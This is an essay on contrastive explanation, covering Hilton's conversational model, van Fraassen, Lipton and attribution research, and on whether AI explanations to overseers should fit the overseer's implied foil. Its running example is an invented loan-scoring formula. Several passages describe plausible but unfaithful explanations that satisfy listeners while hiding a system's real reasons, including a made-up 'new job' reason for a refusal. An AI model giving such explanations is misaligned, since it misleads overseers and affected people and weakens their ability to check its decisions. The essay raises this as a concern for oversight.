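# Hilton's conversational model of explanation and whether AI explanations should answer the overseer's contrast

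## The problem: one decision, several why-questions

Denis Hilton's conversational model of explanation is a theory from social psychology about how people answer why-questions. In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) treated explaining as part of ordinary conversation and argued that every why-question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another. On this view, a good answer must be both true and relevant to the questioner's comparison.

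Hilton wrote about how people explain accidents, choices and other everyday events to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, applied this kind of research to explainable AI, the field that builds methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller thought they had missed three things: people ask why an event happened instead of a particular alternative, they expect to hear one or two causes and rarely the complete set, and explainers choose what to mention based on what the listener already seems to believe.

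If explanation works that way between people, explanations of AI decisions might work better if they addressed the comparison the listener has in mind. Tailoring an explanation means using that comparison to choose which causes to report and how to report them. A tailored explanation can be short and relevant, but tailoring may also make it an inaccurate account of why the system did what it did.

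### Causes, conditions and comparisons

Nearly every event has more causes than anyone would list. A house fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a spark, but people explaining the fire mention the short circuit or the dropped cigarette and leave out the oxygen. Philosophers usually call the short circuit a cause and the oxygen a background condition, which is something the event required but the speaker takes for granted.

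In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, Jonathan Schaffer reviews an old dispute over whether this distinction reflects anything real. John Stuart Mill thought that people pick out "the cause" capriciously, and most philosophers have agreed. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré objected that the choices are too predictable to be capricious, since a lawyer, a historian and a person in the street would all pass over the oxygen. To reconcile these views, Schaffer suggests that the choice looks capricious to people who do not know what the speaker is trying to find out, but that once they know, they largely agree on what counts as a cause.

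Someone who asks why something happened is often asking about a comparison. The philosopher Peter Lipton illustrates this in *Making a Difference* with an example from Hart and Honoré. An Indian peasant blames a famine in India on the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to stock enough food. The two need not disagree. The drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves may explain why India, rather than some other country, has one.

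The fact is the event or decision that a why-question asks about, here the famine in India this year. The foil is the alternative with which the questioner compares it. The peasant's foil is India in an ordinary year, and the official's is another country. Together, a fact and a foil make a contrast, which has the form "why P rather than Q". Speakers often leave the foil out and trust the listener to supply it. In an example from *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), someone who asks why a bird is a crow is more likely to mean "rather than a magpie" than "rather than an emu".

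A contrast also shortens the answer, because the answer can leave out causes that the fact and the foil share. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) illustrates this with a hiring decision. One cause of a company hiring a candidate is that the candidate applied. But the application doesn't explain why the company hired the candidate rather than rejecting them, because the candidate had to apply for either to happen.

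### Who asks about AI decisions

An overseer is a person responsible for checking an AI system's decisions, such as an operator who watches the system run or a reviewer who can overturn them. An auditor is an overseer who examines the system on behalf of others and may not share the interests of the company that provides it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to monitor the systems' operation, spot anomalies and interpret output correctly, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output without enough thought. Credit assessment is one of the high-risk uses, but these duties do not bind anyone yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters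 Into Force* (2026). They will apply to the group that includes credit from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

People subject to a decision also ask why, and in the EU they already have a right to an answer. The leading example is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit standing too low. The Court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how they were used. This requires a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied"; handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court thought that telling the customer how far different data would have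 changed the result could be a suitable explanation. If a firm claims trade secrets, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An authority in an auditor's position may therefore learn more about the same refusal than the customer does.

### A loan refusal with three explanations

An invented lender makes the difficulty easy to see. The lender scores every application with one formula:

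score = 3I − 2D − 4M − 2P

Here I is income in tens of thousands of euros, D is the number of open loans, M is the number of missed payments, and P is 1 for some postcodes and 0 for the rest. The lender approves any application that scores 4 or more.

Anna earns €40,000, has two open loans and one missed payment, and lives in a postcode where the flag is 1. Her score is 12 − 4 − 4 − 2 = 2, so the lender refuses her. Three approved cases are available for comparison.

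| Case | I | D | M | P | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | refused |
| Typical applicant | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | approved |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | approved |
| Anna last year | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | approved |

Suppose a reviewer asks why the lender refused Anna and has the typical applicant in mind. That applicant has the same income and number of loans as Anna, but no missed payment. A missed payment lowers the score by four points, which is the entire gap between Anna's 2 and the typical applicant's 6. The answer for this reviewer is that Anna missed a payment.

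That answer wouldn't help a colleague who approved Ben's application the same morning, because Ben missed a payment too. The difference between Ben and Anna is €10,000 of income, which is worth three points and takes the score from 2 to 5, so the colleague needs to hear about the income.

Anna herself may be thinking of last year, when the same lender approved her with the same income and the same missed payment on file. Her score then was 4, just enough for approval. She has since taken out one more loan, which lowers her score by two points, so the answer to her question is the extra loan.

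All three answers are true, as we can check by changing one fact about Anna at a time in the formula. Without the missed payment, she would score 6. With Ben's income she would score 5, and without the extra loan she would score 4. The lender would have approved her in each case. The answers are also compatible, since the reviewer, the colleague and Anna agree about the model, the data and the decision, and differ only in the foil.

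The lender could instead give everyone the whole calculation: 12 − 4 − 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than 4. This is correct and complete, but the listener still has to find the relevant comparison case and do the subtraction. With four inputs, that takes a minute. With thousands of inputs, or a neural network that combines them in ways nobody can follow by eye, the full calculation is of little use to the person who asked. The Court saw much the same problem with handing over an algorithm.

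The example is simpler than real life in two ways. Each approved case differs from Anna's in exactly one input, whereas real cases, as Lipton points out, seldom if ever differ in just one cause. The formula is also visible, so anyone can check an explanation against it. Overseers of most modern AI systems have nothing so simple to check against.

### Explanations that satisfy and explanations that are faithful

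Suppose the lender's customer service tells Anna that she was refused because she was too new in her job. She did change jobs in the spring, and the reason sounds like one a bank would have, so she accepts it. But the formula has no input for employment, so the explanation that satisfies her has nothing to do with the refusal.

An explanation is faithful when it correctly reports what produced the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged language-processing researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, they write, this "may be the worst-case scenario", because legal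 consequences depend on a reason that played no part in the prediction. They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will ever be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for its use.

Language models have made the distinction more pressing because they can explain their own answers in fluent prose. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, judge these self-explanations highly plausible and "questionably faithful". They cite studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can hide the faults an overseer is looking for, such as reliance on a spurious correlation.

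Herrewijnen and colleagues nevertheless credit self-explanations with letting a language model adjust its terms and level of detail to the listener. They add that in high-stakes settings a fluent, unfaithful explanation may mislead people more than no explanation would. Both points apply to tailoring. The missed payment, the income and the extra loan all come from the formula, so choosing among them to suit the questioner invents nothing. The story about the new job suits its listener just as well, but it is invented. If a system learned only to leave people satisfied, nothing in its training would favour the faithful answer over the invented one.

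### The argument for tailoring

The case for fitting explanations to an overseer's contrast rests on six premises.

1. When overseers ask why an AI system made a decision, their questions carry a contrast, whether or not they state it.
2. A good answer to such a question cites what makes the difference between the fact and the foil.
3. The person or system giving the explanation can identify the contrast that the overseer has in mind.
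4. A method exists that can compute the answer to that contrast from the model.
5. The answer can be faithful to the model and can avoid misleading the overseer.
6. Such answers help overseers to judge the system's decisions better.

If all six hold, explanations for overseers should be tailored to their contrasts.

One premise can fail while the others hold. In the loan example, the fourth is trivially true because anyone can do the subtraction, and the third looks easy only because the example already gives each questioner's foil. Suppose the colleague who approved Ben asks simply, "Why did we refuse Anna?", and the lender's software assumes a comparison with the typical applicant. It reports the missed payment. The computation is correct and the report is true, but the colleague knows that Ben missed a payment too, and may wrongly conclude that the lender holds missed payments against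 some customers and not others. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* identifies the general hazard that the foil a listener perceives may differ from the one the explanation addresses.

Evidence for the sixth premise also cannot replace evidence for the fifth. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights words as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

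## Fact and foil: how a contrast decides which causes explain

The second premise of the argument for tailoring is that a good answer cites what makes the difference between the fact and the foil. Philosophers of science worked on this idea through the 1980s and 1990s. Most agreed that a different foil can call for a different answer. They disagreed about how to use the foil to identify the cause that explains the fact, and about whether anything besides the questioner's interests limits what can count as an explanation.

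### The parts of a why-question

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation answers a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to start with the questions. The foil in "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on which word is stressed. If the stress is on "Adam", the foil is someone else eating the apple. If it is on "apple", the foil is Adam eating some other fruit in the garden, and if it is on "eat", the foil might be Adam handing the apple back to Eve untouched. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back, but not why he ate an apple rather than a pear.

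Van Fraassen represents a why-question as Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩, where Pₖ is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation. The topic is the fact, and the contrast class contains the fact and its foils. The relevance relation fixes what sort of reason the questioner wants, such as an event that led up to the fact, a motive or a function. An answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives it is committed to the claims that Pₖ and A are true, that everything else in X is false, and that A is the sort of reason R picks out.

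The relevance relation matters even when the foil stays the same. Suppose a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on rather than off. If the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb, he is being cheeky, because his father wanted to hear that they are expecting company. But if they are rewiring the house and the father asks the same question because he fears he has caused a short circuit, he needs to hear about the switch.

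Some why-questions have no answer. The standard example is paresis, a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose syphilis went untreated, and in only a few of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son, alone among her sons, has paresis, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But suppose someone asks why he has paresis during a conversation about his country club, where every member has had untreated syphilis. The foils are now the other members, and van Fraassen holds that this question has no answer.

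### Favouring the fact while making it less likely

Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how strongly it favours the fact over the foils, and whether a rival answer makes it irrelevant. The second criterion departs from Carl Hempel's previously dominant theory, which held that a good explanation shows that the event was to be expected. For van Fraassen, an answer can favour the fact over its foils even if it lowers the fact's own probability.

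His example has a thousand possible outcomes, E₁ to E₁₀₀₀, of which E₁ is the one that happened.

| | E₁ | Each of E₂ to E₁₀ | Each of E₁₁ to E₁₀₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.099 | 0.099 | about 0.00001 |
| After the answer | 0.090 | about 0.0009 | about 0.0009 |

In both rows, the probabilities of the thousand outcomes add up to one. E₁ becomes slightly less probable, but it was only as probable as each of nine rivals before, and it is now about 99 times as probable as any other outcome. Van Fraassen thinks an answer that lowers E₁'s probability but favors it over its rivals in this way can still be a good one.

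Van Fraassen offers no formula for favouring, but he names two things that matter. The lowest odds of the fact against any foil should go up, and the number of foils at those lowest odds should go down. These criteria conflict in his own example, where the lowest odds rise from even to about 99 to 1, but the number of foils at the lowest odds also rises, from 9 to 999. He admits he is less confident in this part of the theory than in his analysis of questions.

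The test for irrelevance is easier to apply. Suppose a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, and it rejects Janet. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, but women more often apply to departments that reject most applicants. Once we know that Janet applied to history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances, so her choice of department explains the rejection better than her sex does.

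### Three ways to get from a foil to a cause

Other philosophers asked a narrower question: of all the causes of P, which ones explain why P happened rather than Q?

Dennis Temple, as Lipton presents his approach, answers "Why P rather than Q?" by explaining why P happened and then pointing out that P ruled out Q. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, and that the answer to a contrastive question should give information that would not also have applied to the foil. In his example, he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University in Melbourne invited him. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have been a cause of a visit to Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne instead. Lipton restates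 this as a test that the explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened.

Lipton's alternative, the difference condition, requires a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. Lipton took the idea from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which Hilton also drew on. The method is to compare a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and look for a possible cause present only in the first.

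The table applies the three accounts to the same examples. The third column gives the verdict that most people would find natural.

| Question | Proposed answer | Does it explain? | Temple | Lewis | Lipton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why Monash rather than Oxford? | Only Monash invited him | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Why Monash rather than Oxford? | Monash invited him, but so did Oxford | no | yes | yes | no |
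| Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis? | Only Smith had syphilis | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis? | Smith had syphilis, but so did Jones | no | no | yes | no |
| Why did the mercury rise rather than fall? | The temperature rose | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| Why did the mercury rise rather than break the glass? | The temperature rose | no | yes | no | unclear |

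Temple's account fails on paresis because Smith getting the disease (P) does not rule out Jones getting it too (Q), yet "only Smith had syphilis" is a good answer to why Smith rather than Jones got it. Where P does rule out Q, the account accepts too many explanations, since it implies that whatever explains P also explains why P happened rather than any foil it rules out. Lipton imagines a race at high altitude in which Johnson beats Christie and Williams. If Johnson and Williams both run especially well at altitude and Christie does not, the altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why Johnson won rather than Williams. On Temple's account, it would have to explain both or neither.

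Lewis's test gives the wrong result when Monash and Oxford both invite him. The Monash invitation caused his trip to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it passes, although it cannot explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Smith's syphilis passes in the same way when Jones has syphilis too. We might try to repair the test by applying it to kinds of cause, so that all invitations count as the same kind. The Monash invitation then correctly fails when both universities invited him. But it also fails, wrongly, when only Monash did, because if Lewis goes only where he is invited, an invitation would have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford as well.

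The difference condition avoids this trouble because it depends on what actually happened, namely whether Oxford invited him. But it has difficulty with the thermometer, since with only one thermometer at one moment, there is no second case in which to look for a missing cause. Lewis's test handles this example better, because a rise in temperature would not have caused the mercury to fall but might well have caused the glass to break.

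### What the difference condition leaves open

Lipton acknowledges that the condition is too simple. One gap is what counts as a counterpart, or "corresponding" cause. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that has no bearing on why he chose Monash over Oxford. The relevant counterpart is obviously an invitation from Oxford, yet Lipton has no general rule that picks it out. He also leaves open whether the absence of that cause is enough, or whether the cause must also be one that would have brought Q about.

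Another gap concerns cases that differ in several ways at once, as nearly all real cases do. In the loan example, suppose a reviewer compares Anna with Clara, who earns €30,000, has no open loans and no missed payments, and lives in a flagged postcode. Clara scores 9 − 0 − 0 − 2 = 7, so the lender approves her. Anna's two loans and missed payment count against her, while her higher income counts in her favour.

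At Anna's income, removing either the loans or the missed payments would raise her score to 6 and win her approval, but at Clara's income, removing only one would leave Anna on 3, and she would need both changes. The difference condition doesn't specify which income to hold fixed, so it doesn't determine whether a good explanation of why the lender refused Anna rather than Clara names one difference or both.

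Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, tries to close this gap by requiring a mechanism by which the cited cause ensures that P happens instead of Q. This requirement helps rule out differences that had no influence on the outcome, but it does not help with Anna and Clara. The formula is the whole mechanism there, and although we can read it, we still have to decide which income to use.

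Lipton also assumed that a sensible fact and foil have largely similar histories. Ylikoski reports Eric Barnes's objection that similarity is not enough. For example, Tarja Halonen's victory in Finland's 2000 presidential election and a depression shortly afterwards would have shared much of their history, but it makes little sense to ask why she won rather than becoming depressed. Barnes proposed that fact and foil must be outcomes of the same type of natural causal process. Ylikoski accepts this but finds it hardly clearer than Lipton's version, because Barnes never explains what makes two processes the same type. Two decisions by one lender easily meet Barnes's condition, since the same formula produces both.

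### Two outcomes of one case, or two cases

The thermometer and paresis examples also differ in whether both outcomes could occur together. The mercury could not both rise and fall, but Smith and Jones could both have become ill. Gijsbers (2011) argues in *Explanation and determination* that philosophers had treated these as one kind of contrast because English uses "rather than" for both.

When the contrast is between possible outcomes of one case, a single explanation is enough. Whatever explains why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away also explains why he didn't throw it away. A contrast between two cases, which Gijsbers calls a "contrast of parallels", involves two questions, such as why Smith got paresis rather than escaping it and why Jones escaped it rather than getting it. We answer both by applying the same generalisation, that people get paresis if and only if they have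 untreated syphilis.

Gijsbers uses the distinction to argue against a theory, defended by Temple and John Carroll, that "Why P rather than Q?" simply means "Why P, and why not Q?" The theory seems right for Smith and Jones but fails for Lipton's theatre example. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. When he answers the contrastive question, he can assume that he would see one of the two plays. "Why did you see *Jumpers*?" is harder to answer because he can't assume this.

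Lipton and Ylikoski see less of a divide. On their view, Jones stands in for a healthy Smith. The questioner wants to know what would have been different if Smith had not become ill, holding fixed everything in his past that matched Jones's. This reading also explains why a second case is so useful, because it holds every similarity fixed, including those the questioner doesn't know about.

The loan example supports this. "Why did the lender refuse Anna rather than approve her?" compares two outcomes of one application, and the missed payment, the income and the number of loans are all possible answers. If Ben is the foil instead, the income is the only possible answer left. Miller has since formalized both kinds of contrast.

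### Can anything explain anything?

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had given questioners far too much freedom, as Lloyd and Anderson (1993) explain in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*. In their example, someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and chooses "astral influence" as the relevance relation. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets that day then counts as a relevant answer. With a suitable choice of relation, any true statement could explain any other.

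If the objection succeeded, it would also damage the case for tailoring explanations. A questioner who could decide what counts as relevant could turn any true statement into an explanation, and a good explanation would only have to fit the questioner's interests.

Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that Kitcher and Salmon overlooked a restriction in van Fraassen's text: "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". The candidate factors come from accepted science, and the questioner's interests determine which of them are relevant. Since astrology is not accepted science, the question about Kennedy should be rejected. But people can't reject questions at will. Suppose that only one person in a study develops lung cancer, and a colleague asks whether smoking history explains it. A scientist can't dismiss the question because a tarot reader called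 smoking harmless. Without a scientific theory that makes smoking irrelevant, the scientist can only say "I don't know".

This answers the objection, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* calls the result "rather deflationary". A scientific explanation becomes any explanation that uses current science and a relation that scientists currently accept, which is less than many philosophers had hoped to learn. Accepted science may also be mistaken, although Lloyd and Anderson point out that nobody has a better way to find out which relations are objective. The lender's formula limits relevance more firmly. It ignores employment, so Anna's interests could not make her change of job relevant to the refusal.

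Van Fraassen's best-known story seems to give interests a larger role than this. A guest complains that the shadow of a tower spoils tea on the terrace. The host explains the shadow's length by the height of the tower, which he says he built to commemorate Marie Antoinette. A maid tells the guest that the host really chose the height so that the shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love to a woman he later killed. In her version, the shadow appears to explain the tower's height. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kitcher and Salmon objected that the host's desire for a shadow explains the height, and the shadow itself does not. Van Fraassen comes close to agreeing, since he describes the cause in the maid's version as a person's desires. The story therefore shows that interests can change which cause we attend to, but not that they can reverse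 cause and effect.

### Does every why-question have a foil?

Gijsbers thinks every why-question can be treated as contrastive. If no particular foil is in view, "Why P?" can always become "Why P rather than not P?", which gives philosophers a single theory for all explanations. Temple objected that people are often just puzzled by P, with no alternative in mind. Ylikoski accepts this point about people but thinks it doesn't count against the contrastive theory, because the theory concerns what an explanation can explain, whatever the questioner was thinking.

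Lewis has a stronger counterexample, which does not depend on anyone's state of mind. An atom of radon-222 has a 50% chance of decaying within 3.825 days. If one does decay in that time, the decay has a causal history, and Lewis holds that information about this history explains why the atom decayed. But it can't explain why the atom decayed rather than staying intact, because the history would have been the same either way and there is no difference to cite. Only the plain question has an answer, so it can't be the same question as the contrastive one.

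A defender of the contrastive view could reply that the plain question already had a different foil, perhaps a stable atom. Radon-222 decayed, and a stable atom would not have, because radon-222 is unstable. Van Fraassen similarly says that we can explain an atom's decay as the decay of a uranium atom, but not as a decay at that particular time. On this reply, every why-question still has a foil, but "not P" is no longer the right foil for every question, so someone has to find the right one. The argument for tailoring requires only that overseers' questions usually have a foil, which depends on how people ask questions.

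### What interests decide and what facts decide

These debates suggest that the questioner's interests determine the question, while the answer depends on the facts. Lewis gives the example of a man who believes that every good explanation reveals the sinister doings of the CIA. If the CIA did play a part in an event, we should tell him, because that is the part of the story he cares about. If it did not, we should tell him so, because a false explanation gains no merit from being what he hopes to hear.

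Much of the division survives, but interests decide more than the phrase "why P rather than Q" suggests. The porch light example shows that someone must also choose the kind of cause. Van Fraassen concedes that context determines which background knowledge we use to judge an answer, and says that neither he nor his rivals can say much about how we select that knowledge.

Someone must also choose what to hold fixed. Van Fraassen takes an example from Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a civic planner blames a fatal crash on tall shrubs at a bend, while a carriage-builder blames a defective brake. The planner holds the brakes fixed and asks what would have happened without the shrubs, and the carriage-builder does the reverse. Both may be right, but nobody can hold the brakes fixed and vary them at the same time. Once someone has chosen to hold the shrubs fixed, it is a matter of fact whether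 better brakes would have prevented the crash.

An explainer who has correctly identified the foil may therefore still have to choose which causes to mention, and the listener may not notice that choice. When the reviewer asks why the lender refused Anna rather than Clara, the lender can truthfully mention the loans, the missed payment or both.

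## How people pick one cause: Hilton's abnormal conditions

People who answer why-questions usually name just one cause, although philosophers can leave open the choice between Anna's loans and her missed payment. Hilton's account of how people choose that cause grew out of attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour.

### Kelley's comedian

Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that ordinary people look for causes much as scientists do, by checking what varies along with the effect. Suppose John laughs at a comedian. The cause might lie in John (the person), in the comedian (the stimulus) or in the occasion. Kelley thought people use three kinds of information to decide:

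- Consensus is high if other people also laugh at this comedian. If hardly anyone else does, the cause is probably something about John.
- Distinctiveness is high if John laughs at hardly any other comedian. In that case the cause is probably something about this comedian.
- Consistency is high if John has usually laughed at this comedian before. If he never has, the cause is probably something about the occasion.

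McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested Kelley's theory on Yale undergraduates. Sixty-four read descriptions of 16 events, each with information about whether consensus, distinctiveness and consistency were high or low. Another 23 read only the descriptions. Kelley had predicted that people would name the person as the cause when consensus and distinctiveness were low and consistency was high, and 86% of answers did, compared with 24% among students who read only the descriptions. He had also predicted that people would name the stimulus when all three were high, and 61% of answers did, compared with 18%.

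Other results were harder to explain. Consensus accounted for only 3% of the variation in answers, compared with 10% for distinctiveness and 20% for consistency. The combination of high consensus, low distinctiveness and high consistency was also puzzling. Here everyone laughs at this comedian, John laughs at every comedian, and he has always laughed at this one. Laughter occurs in every case described, so nothing varies with it. The psychologists Jaspars, Hewstone and Fincham, who later turned Kelley's idea into a strict logical model, concluded that people should be unable to name a cause. But 45% of the answers in McArthur's study named the person, and another 35% named the person and the stimulus together.

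### The bent rail

Hart and Honoré had already addressed the problem of choosing one cause in legal cases. Hilton illustrates their solution with a train crash. The train would not have crashed if it had been travelling more slowly, if it had been carrying less weight, or if the track had not had a bent rail. But the train normally travels at that speed with that load and arrives safely, so people compare the crash with a normal journey and blame the rail.

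What counts as normal depends on the setting. Oxygen is a background condition of most fires. But Hart and Honoré thought we could sensibly call it the cause if a fire broke out in part of a process that a factory takes care to keep free of oxygen.

Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, built this idea into what they called the abnormal conditions focus model. An abnormal condition is a necessary condition of an event that is absent in the normal case used for comparison. On this model, people choose a cause in four steps:

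1. They identify the event that needs explaining.
2. They use what they know about the world to work out what normally happens in such a situation.
3. They look for a condition that the event required and that the normal case lacks.
4. They name that condition as the cause and treat the conditions common to both cases as background.

This resembles Lipton's difference condition, except that the normal case is the foil when nobody specifies another. It also suggests how someone might choose between Anna's loans and her missed payment. Only the missed payment distinguishes her from the typical applicant, so it is the abnormal condition, and the model predicts that people would mention it first.

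The model also gives Kelley's three kinds of information a different role, which is to supply cases to compare with the event. Learning that hardly anyone else laughs at the comedian makes John look unusual, and learning that John laughs at no other comedian makes this comedian look unusual. How much people learn from either fact depends on what they already expected.

### The dancers and the shopper

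Hilton and Slugoski returned to the puzzling combination of high consensus, low distinctiveness and high consistency. In one of their examples, which came from McArthur, Ralph trips over Joan's feet while dancing with her. Almost everyone else who dances with Joan trips over her feet, Ralph trips over almost every other partner's feet, and he has almost always tripped over Joan's in the past. In another example, Sally buys something at a supermarket. Almost everyone else buys something there, Sally buys something at almost every other supermarket, and she has almost always bought something at this one.

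The two examples follow the same pattern, but people explained them differently. They attributed the tripping to something special about Ralph and something special about Joan, even when the two were apart. For the shopping, they chose the answer that nothing was special about Sally, the supermarket or the occasion.

Hilton explains the difference with a pair of two-by-two tables, which leave out consistency for simplicity. In the tables, 1 means the event happens and ½ means it happens sometimes.

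| | Joan | Other partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ralph | 1 | 1 |
| Other dancers | 1 | ½ |

| | This supermarket | Other supermarkets |
|---|---|---|
| Sally | 1 | 1 |
| Other shoppers | 1 | 1 |

The experimenters supplied three of the four cells in each table, and those three are the same across the tables. The experimenters gave no information for the bottom right cell, which covers how other people behave with other partners or in other shops. Hilton argues that people fill it in from their own knowledge. Most people buy something on most visits to a supermarket, but dancers trip over each other only some of the time.

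Because of this one cell, the row for other dancers averages (1 + ½) ÷ 2 = ¾, while Ralph's row averages 1. Ralph therefore makes a difference of ¼, and the same calculation on the columns gives ¼ for Joan. In the supermarket table every row and column averages 1, so neither Sally nor the shop makes any difference.

Hilton describes the dancing result as two separate effects. Strictly speaking, the numbers also contain an interaction. Ralph is no more likely than anyone else to trip when dancing with Joan, but he is more likely than other people to trip when dancing with other partners. We would expect this if either person's clumsiness were enough to cause a stumble.

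Hilton and Slugoski tested the explanation in two experiments. In the first, people judged how much they learned about the person or the stimulus from each piece of information. They learned something about Joan from hearing that everyone trips over her feet, but little about a supermarket from hearing that everyone buys something there. In the second, these differences predicted which causes people named.

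McArthur's students who received no extra information also seem to have relied on what they already knew. For four unusual events, such as Henry getting a birdie at golf, they named the person as the cause 37 times and the stimulus once. McArthur attributed this to everyone knowing that such events are rare. But the students also favoured the person in four everyday events, by 35 to 3. The abnormal conditions model doesn't explain that preference. One of the everyday events was Sue being afraid of a dog, and it isn't obvious why Sue should seem more unusual than the dog.

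### Does a cause have to be abnormal?

Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick agreed that people fill in missing information, but thought that abnormality was the wrong test for a cause. Cheng and Novick (1992), in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, proposed that people compare two probabilities:

Δp = P(effect when the factor is present) − P(effect when the factor is absent)

People calculate this difference over a "focal set", the group of cases they have in mind. If it is noticeably above zero, they regard the factor as a cause. Suppose someone is thinking about 100 days in a forest. Lightning struck on ten of them, and fires started on two of those ten and on none of the other 90. For lightning, Δp = 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. Oxygen was present on all 100 days, so there is no probability of fire without oxygen to subtract, and the calculation can't identify oxygen as a cause. People still recognise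 it as a condition for fire because they can think of other cases in which it makes a difference.

Cheng and Novick (1990) tested an earlier version of the idea in *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction*. They gave 91 students 15 problems with information about every combination of person, stimulus and occasion, so the students did not have to guess any of it. The students' answers changed as the formula predicted, even between problems with the same consensus, distinctiveness and consistency. The students showed no general preference for blaming the person and did not neglect consensus. Cheng and Novick argue that the abnormal conditions model would have predicted no cause for most of these problems, because the effect was too common to count as abnormal.

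In another study, with Angela Fratianne, they gave students only the usual three kinds of information and asked what the students assumed about the missing cases. Those assumptions predicted the causes that a large majority of the students then named. The result supports Hilton's view that people fill in the missing cases, but it counts against abnormality as the test for a cause.

By 1991 Hilton was also describing people's reasoning as an informal analysis of variance on the completed table, which brought him close to Cheng and Novick. He cited work by Gavanski and Wells showing that people name normal conditions when asked to explain a normal state of affairs. Both points suggest that something counts as a cause because it differs between the cases being compared. Normality matters because, unless told otherwise, people tend to compare an event with what usually happens.

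Hilton still disagreed with Cheng and Novick about why people leave out oxygen when they explain a fire. Hilton thought speakers leave out conditions that listeners already know about. Cheng and Novick say their later experiments showed that conversational rules of this kind could not explain the distinction between causes and background conditions.

### Explaining an act and judging a person

One problem with Kelley's theory was that it seemed to combine two tasks. Hilton separates explaining a particular event from deciding what someone or something is generally like (attributing a disposition).

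Suppose Paul helps Linda. Almost everyone who knows Linda helps her, and Paul helps almost everyone he knows, but he has hardly ever helped Linda before. Something about this occasion must explain why he helped her now. We would still call Paul a helpful person, because he helps nearly everybody.

According to Hilton, we use Mill's method of difference to explain why Paul helped Linda on this occasion, comparing it with occasions when he did not. To judge Paul's character, we use Mill's method of agreement, which looks for what many cases of the same effect have in common, as many cases of helping have Paul in common. When Hilton asked people about dispositions, their answers mostly followed the method of agreement, and consensus had no effect on their judgments of the person. He suggests that participants in earlier experiments sometimes judged the person's character when the experimenter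 wanted to know the cause of the event. That could help explain why consensus had seemed so unimportant.

The four studies in *Relating Covariation Information to Causal Dimensions through Principles of Contrast and Invariance* found a similar pattern, in which consensus had the strongest effect on where people located the cause and consistency had the strongest effect on how stable they thought it was.

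The distinction matters for anyone who checks decisions. The missed payment may explain why the lender refused Anna rather than the typical applicant, but it does not show that the lender generally refuses people with missed payments, and the lender approved Ben, who also had one.

### One logic, several foils

Hilton thought several supposedly rival theories of attribution used the same kind of comparison with different foils. Besides his own model and that of Jaspars, Hewstone and Fincham, he discussed Jones and Davis's theory of what people's choices reveal about them, Fincham and Jaspars's theory of responsibility, and Schank and Abelson's work on plans and goals.

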